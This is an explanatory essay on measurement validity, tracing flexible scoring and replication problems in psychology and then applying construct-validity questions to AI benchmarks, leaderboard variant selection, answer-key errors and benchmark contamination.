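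In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect and two outcome measures that correlated at 0.5. When the researcher could test each measure and their average, the false-positive rate was 9.5%, compared with 14% for three unrelated tests. A choice most readers would never notice had nearly doubled the nominal rate of 5%. When the researcher could also add participants, control for gender and drop an experimental condition, the rate reached 61%. Flexible measurement is therefore most dangerous when combined with other kinds of flexibility.

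The standard example from real data is the competitive reaction time task, which psychologists use to measure aggression in the laboratory. A participant plays a game of speed against a usually fictitious opponent and sets the volume and length of a blast of noise that the opponent will hear after losing. Researchers can score aggression as the average volume, the average length, some combination of the two, the setting on the first round only, or the number of very loud blasts. In 2014 Malte Elson and colleagues applied at least 13 scoring methods from published articles to data from three studies. The size and statistical significance of the effects differed greatly between methods.

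Hyatt, Chester and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in *Analytic Flexibility in Laboratory Aggression Paradigms* (2019), finding that correlations between aggression scores and personality traits varied only slightly with the scoring method. This is compatible with Elson and colleagues' finding that the choice of score can decide whether a particular study has a significant result, which may happen even when the estimates are fairly close, if they lie near the threshold. The later result suggests that the choice matters less for broad patterns. Researchers have to check whether scoring changes a conclusion for each task and question.

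None of this shows that researchers exploit this freedom. The best evidence that some do comes from *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* (Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025). It analysed more than 30,000 alphas from the American Psychological Association's journals, more than 89,000 from industrial and organisational psychology journals, and more than 67,000 from a database of psychological tests. If nobody cared about thresholds, the number of alphas should change smoothly from one value to the next. But there were too many at exactly 0.70, and Hussey and colleagues conclude that justifiable practices can't explain the excess.

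The excess of reported alphas at 0.70 could arise because researchers drop items until alpha reaches 0.70, leave out an alpha such as 0.68, or fail to get studies with such alphas published. Only dropping items changes the score, and so potentially the study's main result. Flake and colleagues saw numerous articles that cited alpha to justify removing items, so some of the excess probably arises this way. But a researcher who drops an item to reach 0.70 is trying to make the scale look reliable, and may not know how this will affect the main result. The excess is therefore strong evidence of selection around a reliability threshold, but only indirect evidence that researchers choose scores to get the findings they want.

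### Whether findings become harder to replicate

Goos and colleagues originally planned to combine their criteria into one index of questionable measurement practices (QMPs) and test directly whether it was linked to replication. In their preprint, *Assessing Reliable and Valid Measurement as a Prerequisite for Informative Replications*, they reported that QMPs in the replication studies were associated with lower replicability, but they found no association between replicability and the reliability of measures in the original studies.

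In the article they published in September 2026, Goos and colleagues report this result only in a supplement. They explain that they couldn't validate the index, partly because the studies reported too little information, and that presenting results based on it would be misleading. This was the right decision by the standards they apply to others, because a count of missing details is itself a measure, and nobody has shown that a higher count means worse measurement. They also had too few scales with known reliability to test properly whether reliability predicts replication, so the null result in the preprint is weak evidence too.

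Even with a better index, the association would be hard to interpret. It concerned measurement practices in the replications, and a vague replication protocol can't have made the original finding false. Careless replicators might have measured the outcome badly and missed a real effect, or one Many Labs project might have combined brief protocols with studies that were unlikely to replicate for other reasons. These explanations would be difficult to separate with 56 replications from four projects.

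There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a simple link. Schimmack, in *Gaslighting about Replication Failures* (2023), points out that an invalid measure can give highly replicable results. The hair-length test of intelligence from his earlier paper, for example, would replicate perfectly. People's wish to look good can make two questionnaires correlate in every sample. In an experiment, systematic error makes the effect look smaller, but equally so in the original study and the replication.

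His argument works only if both teams measure the same thing in the same way, and often they don't. Goos and colleagues found that replicators had modified 54.5% of the measures. In one replication, they cut a 48-item measure of conscientiousness to two items. Suppose a treatment improves the true score by half a standard deviation, and each team tests 64 treated people and 64 controls. If the original team's scale has a reliability of 0.90, that team has about a 76% chance of a significant result. If the replicators' shorter scale has a reliability of 0.50, the added random error lowers their chance to about 51%, so they may fail to replicate a true finding.

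Hidden choices of score could also cause replications to fail. If a researcher tries several scores and reports only the one that happened to be significant, a replication with that score will usually find nothing, because the original result was luck. An invalid scale, by contrast, may produce a finding that replicates but is misunderstood, if everyone uses the scale in the same way.

Nobody knows how many failures to replicate have either cause. Flake reports that 16 of the Reproducibility Project's 100 replication reports mentioned a problem or concern with measurement. More than 60 of the replications failed to give a significant result, so the reported problems could explain only a minority of the failures, even if each one caused a failure. There may have been more problems, since the teams didn't commonly evaluate their measures. To find out, researchers could repeat the same studies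 with stronger and weaker versions of each measure, randomly assign participants to a version, and see how often the result replicates with each.

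## The same doubts about tests of AI capability

When a company says that its AI model can reason, its evidence is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Reasoning, like depression, is a construct, because people see only a model's answers and infer the ability from them. The measure includes the tasks, the scoring rule and the way the tester runs the model, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts it gets.

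GSM8K, a popular benchmark, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. A model gets a point when its final number matches the answer key. A high score is good evidence that the model can solve such problems. We need a further argument to conclude that it can reason, just as we do to conclude from a questionnaire total that someone is depressed.

AI researchers seem to have developed these doubts largely without Flake and Fried. Three works from 2025 apply construct validity to benchmarks at length: *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues; *Measurement to Meaning*, by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues; and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns that appeared online in February 2026. None cites Flake and Fried, but all three draw on Cronbach and Meehl. Salaudeen and colleagues also use Messick and acknowledge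 Borsboom's opposing view.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. In a check on 50 articles, it had wrongly discarded one of the nine that people would have kept. Twenty-nine experts narrowed the 522 to the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, then answered a fixed list of questions about each.

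| What the article did | Share of 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Contested ideas such as harmlessness were the subject of 47.8% of the definitions. Random sampling was rare, but 55.2% of the benchmarks at least partly used targeted sampling, in which the creators define a range of tasks and choose items from across it. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and 27.0% did so in part. Convenient data can leave out part of the construct. For example, students take the American mathematics exam AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make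 the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions therefore won't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Comparing the 53.4% for validity with the 13% that Flake and colleagues found in social and personality psychology doesn't show which field is more careful. Flake's figure covers only factor analysis, while Bean and colleagues accepted much looser evidence, such as the use of tasks from real programming work.

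The review has its own reliability problem. Two experts independently coded 46 of the articles and agreed only 54% of the time on whether an article defined its construct. On an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.07 on this question, 0.12 on how the creators sampled tasks and 0.31 on whether the creators argued for validity. The average over all 30 questions was 0.52. So the figure of 78.2% depends heavily on who read the articles. The question may have been vague, or many of the definitions may have been too vague for experts to tell whether they counted.

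### The checklist beside the six questions

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who create benchmarks. Much of it matches Flake and Fried's six questions.

| Flake and Fried's question | Closest request in the checklist |
|---|---|
| What is the construct? | Define it, state its scope and measure any sub-abilities separately |
| Why and how did you select the measure? | Give reasons for the tasks and scoring rule, and compare the benchmark with existing ones |
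| What exactly did you use? | Partly covered: say whether the tasks come from an earlier dataset |
| How did you turn answers into scores? | Check any program that extracts answers from the model's text |
| Did you modify the measure? | Explain the changes and compare results on the old and new versions |
| Did you create it on the fly? | No close match |

The checklist goes further in some ways by having creators check whether models have already seen the tasks, test whether a demanding answer format lowers scores, report uncertainty and study models' errors.

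The advice on new measures is nearly opposite in the two fields. Elson and colleagues want psychologists to stop inventing scales, whereas Bean and colleagues say benchmark creators should prefer new datasets to reused ones, partly because old tasks may have ended up in the text that models learn from. That is sensible, but evidence that an old benchmark is valid doesn't automatically transfer to its replacement, a problem Elson would recognise.

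Flake and Fried also put their questions to anyone who uses a measure, whereas the checklist is for the creators of benchmarks. None of its items requires reporting the exact prompt, tools or number of attempts behind a published score. A company could run an excellent benchmark in an unusual way and report only the result without breaking any rule on the list. Bean and colleagues do touch on this problem when they discuss GSM8K, recommending that a calculator be built into the benchmark so that scores don't depend on whether the tester supplied one.

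### Prompts, answer keys and attempts

Suppose a developer can choose among four prompts, allow tools or not, count one attempt or the best of four, and use either of two judges to mark the answers. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible scores for one model. Many of them will be close together, like the 1,023 totals a ten-item questionnaire can give depending on which items are counted, but a reader who sees one score can't know where it falls among the 32.

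The judge might be a person, another language model or an answer key. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% at least partly required an exact match with a key, and 17.1% used a language model as a judge. Keys can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, in which 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 correctly would score about 84%, and a model that scored higher would have to match some of the key's wrong answers. The reviewers chose questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam.

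The number of attempts can change a score far more. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They arranged the tasks in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Under a strict rule that required correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%. The least consistent model scored about 99% under a lenient rule that allowed several tries and about 19% under the strict rule.

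Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). So the strict score can be lower without revealing a weakness that the single-try score missed. It shows how the same small error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right, such as a firm that processes invoices without human checks. A person who reads each answer and can ask again may reasonably care more about the lenient score. Both are fair measures, but of different things, so anyone who reports only one should say which.

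The 86% also doesn't measure how often these models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting task that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they kept only tasks on which failure would look absurd. The total also mixes different abilities. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. A model that reads perfectly but sees badly could get the same total as one with the opposite problem. The depression scale that added unrelated mood and sleep items together had a similar problem.

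### Private variants on a leaderboard

Developers can also choose which version of a model to report. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a public website whose ranking of chatbots had become the best known. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses a statistical model to turn the votes into scores, and a chatbot earns more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

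The Arena let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March that year. They found none from academic laboratories. This resembles the heating trial, where readers of the article saw only one of four depression scales, except that the Arena's readers had no supplement to consult.

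To see how much luck could matter, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models fell between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise and doesn't show a fault in the voting. The bias comes from keeping the higher score. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 10 identical variants would then score about 17 points above its true score on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points above.

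Real variants differ in quality, so a company that picks the top scorer will also tend to pick a better model, and part of the gain is real. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1097 and 1059. The winner's published score will still be too high on average. The size of the bias is uncertain. Their paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which can't both be right for the same simulation.

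Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company with models on the Arena, and they disclose this. But readers don't have to trust them to accept their main remedy, which is for the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company may test at once. Readers could then allow for luck themselves.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

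Salaudeen and colleagues propose that researchers begin with the claim they want to make. Some claims are about a criterion, something people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. Others are about a construct, such as reasoning. The further the claim goes beyond the test, the more evidence it needs.

Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a developer claims only that a model answers such questions well, the score nearly establishes it, though the developer still has to show that the questions cover the three subjects fairly and that the result holds for other question sets and formats. If the claim is that the model will do well on a different test, such as a doctoral qualifying exam, someone has to check that GPQA scores predict scores on that exam. GPQA's creators showed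 that experts did better than non-experts, which is encouraging, but they had no evidence that GPQA scores predict scores on other tests.

A claim about general reasoning needs all of this and more. GPQA scores would have to agree with scores on other reasoning tests more than with scores on memory tests, as Campbell and Fiske asked. Researchers would also need a theory of how scientific reasoning relates to, say, medical reasoning before using GPQA to predict how well a model diagnoses patients. Salaudeen and colleagues say that no such theory, called a nomological network, exists for AI. Psychologists have had trouble building one for people since 1955, so AI researchers probably won't have one soon.

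Salaudeen and colleagues agree with Messick that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. But unlike him, they don't count every kind of validity as construct validity, so they can accept a narrow claim without a theory of reasoning. They acknowledge that the grades they give each claim are subjective. Their approach is most useful for rejecting exaggerated claims. For example, a developer who has only a GPQA score can still report it without making a claim about "reasoning".

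### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

Kearns tries to estimate the abilities themselves. No single benchmark is trustworthy, but errors peculiar to one may matter less when researchers combine many. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, an older benchmark. The tasks are multiple-choice and range from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The best models once scored below the average person on them, so his results provide little evidence about the newest models.

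Psychologists would normally apply factor analysis to such data. The trouble is that bigger models tend to do better at everything. A factor that looks like general intelligence may be only a stand-in for size, meaning the number of adjustable values (parameters) inside the model. Kearns therefore combined two equations, which in simplified form are:

benchmark score = loading × ability + measurement error

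ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + everything else that affects it

The loading is how strongly a task depends on an ability. The second equation lets size affect ability without treating the two as the same. He also stretched the scale of the scores before fitting the model, because accuracy rises in an S-shaped curve from chance to 100%.

In ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns's model stretched the scale and allowed for size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor was mainly a proxy for size, but his own results make this doubtful. When he stretched the scale without allowing for size, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale seems to have broken up the general factor, and the allowance for size added little.

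He then hid each group of tasks in turn and predicted how the best fifth of models would score on it. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that doesn't account for measurement error. It did better on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average advantage came from a single group. Both methods did much better than predictions from model size alone, which had an error of 3.56, so the scores contain information about models beyond their size.

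Kearns calls his estimates construct valid as far as these tasks allow, which seems too generous. He worked out what the abilities might be only after seeing which tasks went together, and all four of the statistical models he compared fitted the data acceptably by the usual standards. Maul's questionnaires are a reason not to rely on such fit. Kearns accepts that the next step is to state a theory of the abilities in advance and test it.

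### Where people and models differ

AI researchers have one advantage over psychologists, which is that anyone with access to a model and a public benchmark can rerun the test with another prompt or scoring rule. Nobody can repeat the heated-chamber treatment on Janssen's patients as they were in 2013. Borsboom's causal standard may also be easier to meet for models. Kearns suggests altering the circuits inside a model that seem to produce an ability and seeing whether scores change, an experiment nobody could do on a person's depression. But outsiders can't rerun a test on a private variant, and old models become unavailable. By April 2025, according to Singh and colleagues, the Arena had quietly almost stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 public models.

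A bigger difference is that a model may have learned the answers. Developers train models on much of the internet, which includes many benchmarks, so this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Bean and colleagues note that models have done significantly worse on new problems written to resemble GSM8K, probably for this reason. The problem doesn't affect every test equally. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 puzzles about finding the best explanation. The puzzles that people found hard were mostly the ones that models got wrong, with a correlation of 0.67 between their accuracies. Models that had memorised the answers should have got nearly everything right, so this is good evidence against wholesale memorisation of those puzzles, though a model that had seen some of them, or many similar ones,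 might show the same pattern.

Questionnaires designed for people are harder to interpret when a model fills them in. Comparing the two requires measurement invariance between people and models, and there is evidence against it. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests systems that companies might use to simulate human survey respondents. When the testers reworded a question about values, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time. One system, Scout, did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so every time. But on personality items, Scout agreed with opposite statements more often than people do. A psychologist who saw only the repeated answers would call Scout reliable, and might miss the contradictions in its answers.

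The order of the options also affects people and models differently. On a question about attention to politics, reversing the order lowered the share of people who chose a particular answer by about 4 points. The share fell by about 11 points for a model from Mistral and barely changed for three other systems. Alpha can even be undefined. If a tester runs one model a hundred times and it always gives the same answers, the total score has no variance, and the formula for alpha divides zero by zero.

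Evidence that a test is valid for people therefore doesn't carry over to models, and researchers have to collect new evidence for models. None of this proves that models lack personality traits or reasoning. Kearns similarly thinks that researchers would distort theories of human intelligence by applying them to models unchanged.

### Using a score without a theory

A developer deciding which model to buy might reply that she doesn't need a theory of reasoning if the model with the higher benchmark score usually writes better code for her. Salaudeen and colleagues largely agree. If scores on olympiad mathematics reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, people can use them for that purpose without knowing what ability they reflect. Employers used the test with wooden blocks in the same way. Shared benchmarks have a good record as predictors, since methods that improve results on several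 of them tend to help on new tasks too.

Comparisons between models may also be safer than absolute claims. *CogGym* (2026) gave models tasks from published experiments on human thinking and found that all were far from matching people's judgements. Two leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, and the paper concludes that models' rankings are more stable than their scores. If so, researchers may be able to use a test to judge which of two models thinks more like a person, even if they can't use it to judge whether either one does.

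This reply seems right for the buyer, as long as somebody has checked the prediction for the kind of work she needs. It doesn't help a company that advertises general reasoning, or a regulator who uses benchmarks to decide which models are dangerous, as the European Union's AI Act allows. Both are making claims about situations nobody has tested, and need a reason to expect the score to predict performance there.

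Test scores that predicted general ability in earlier models can also stop doing so once developers train for the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark whose results had closely tracked the Arena's. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but it improved little on other tasks.
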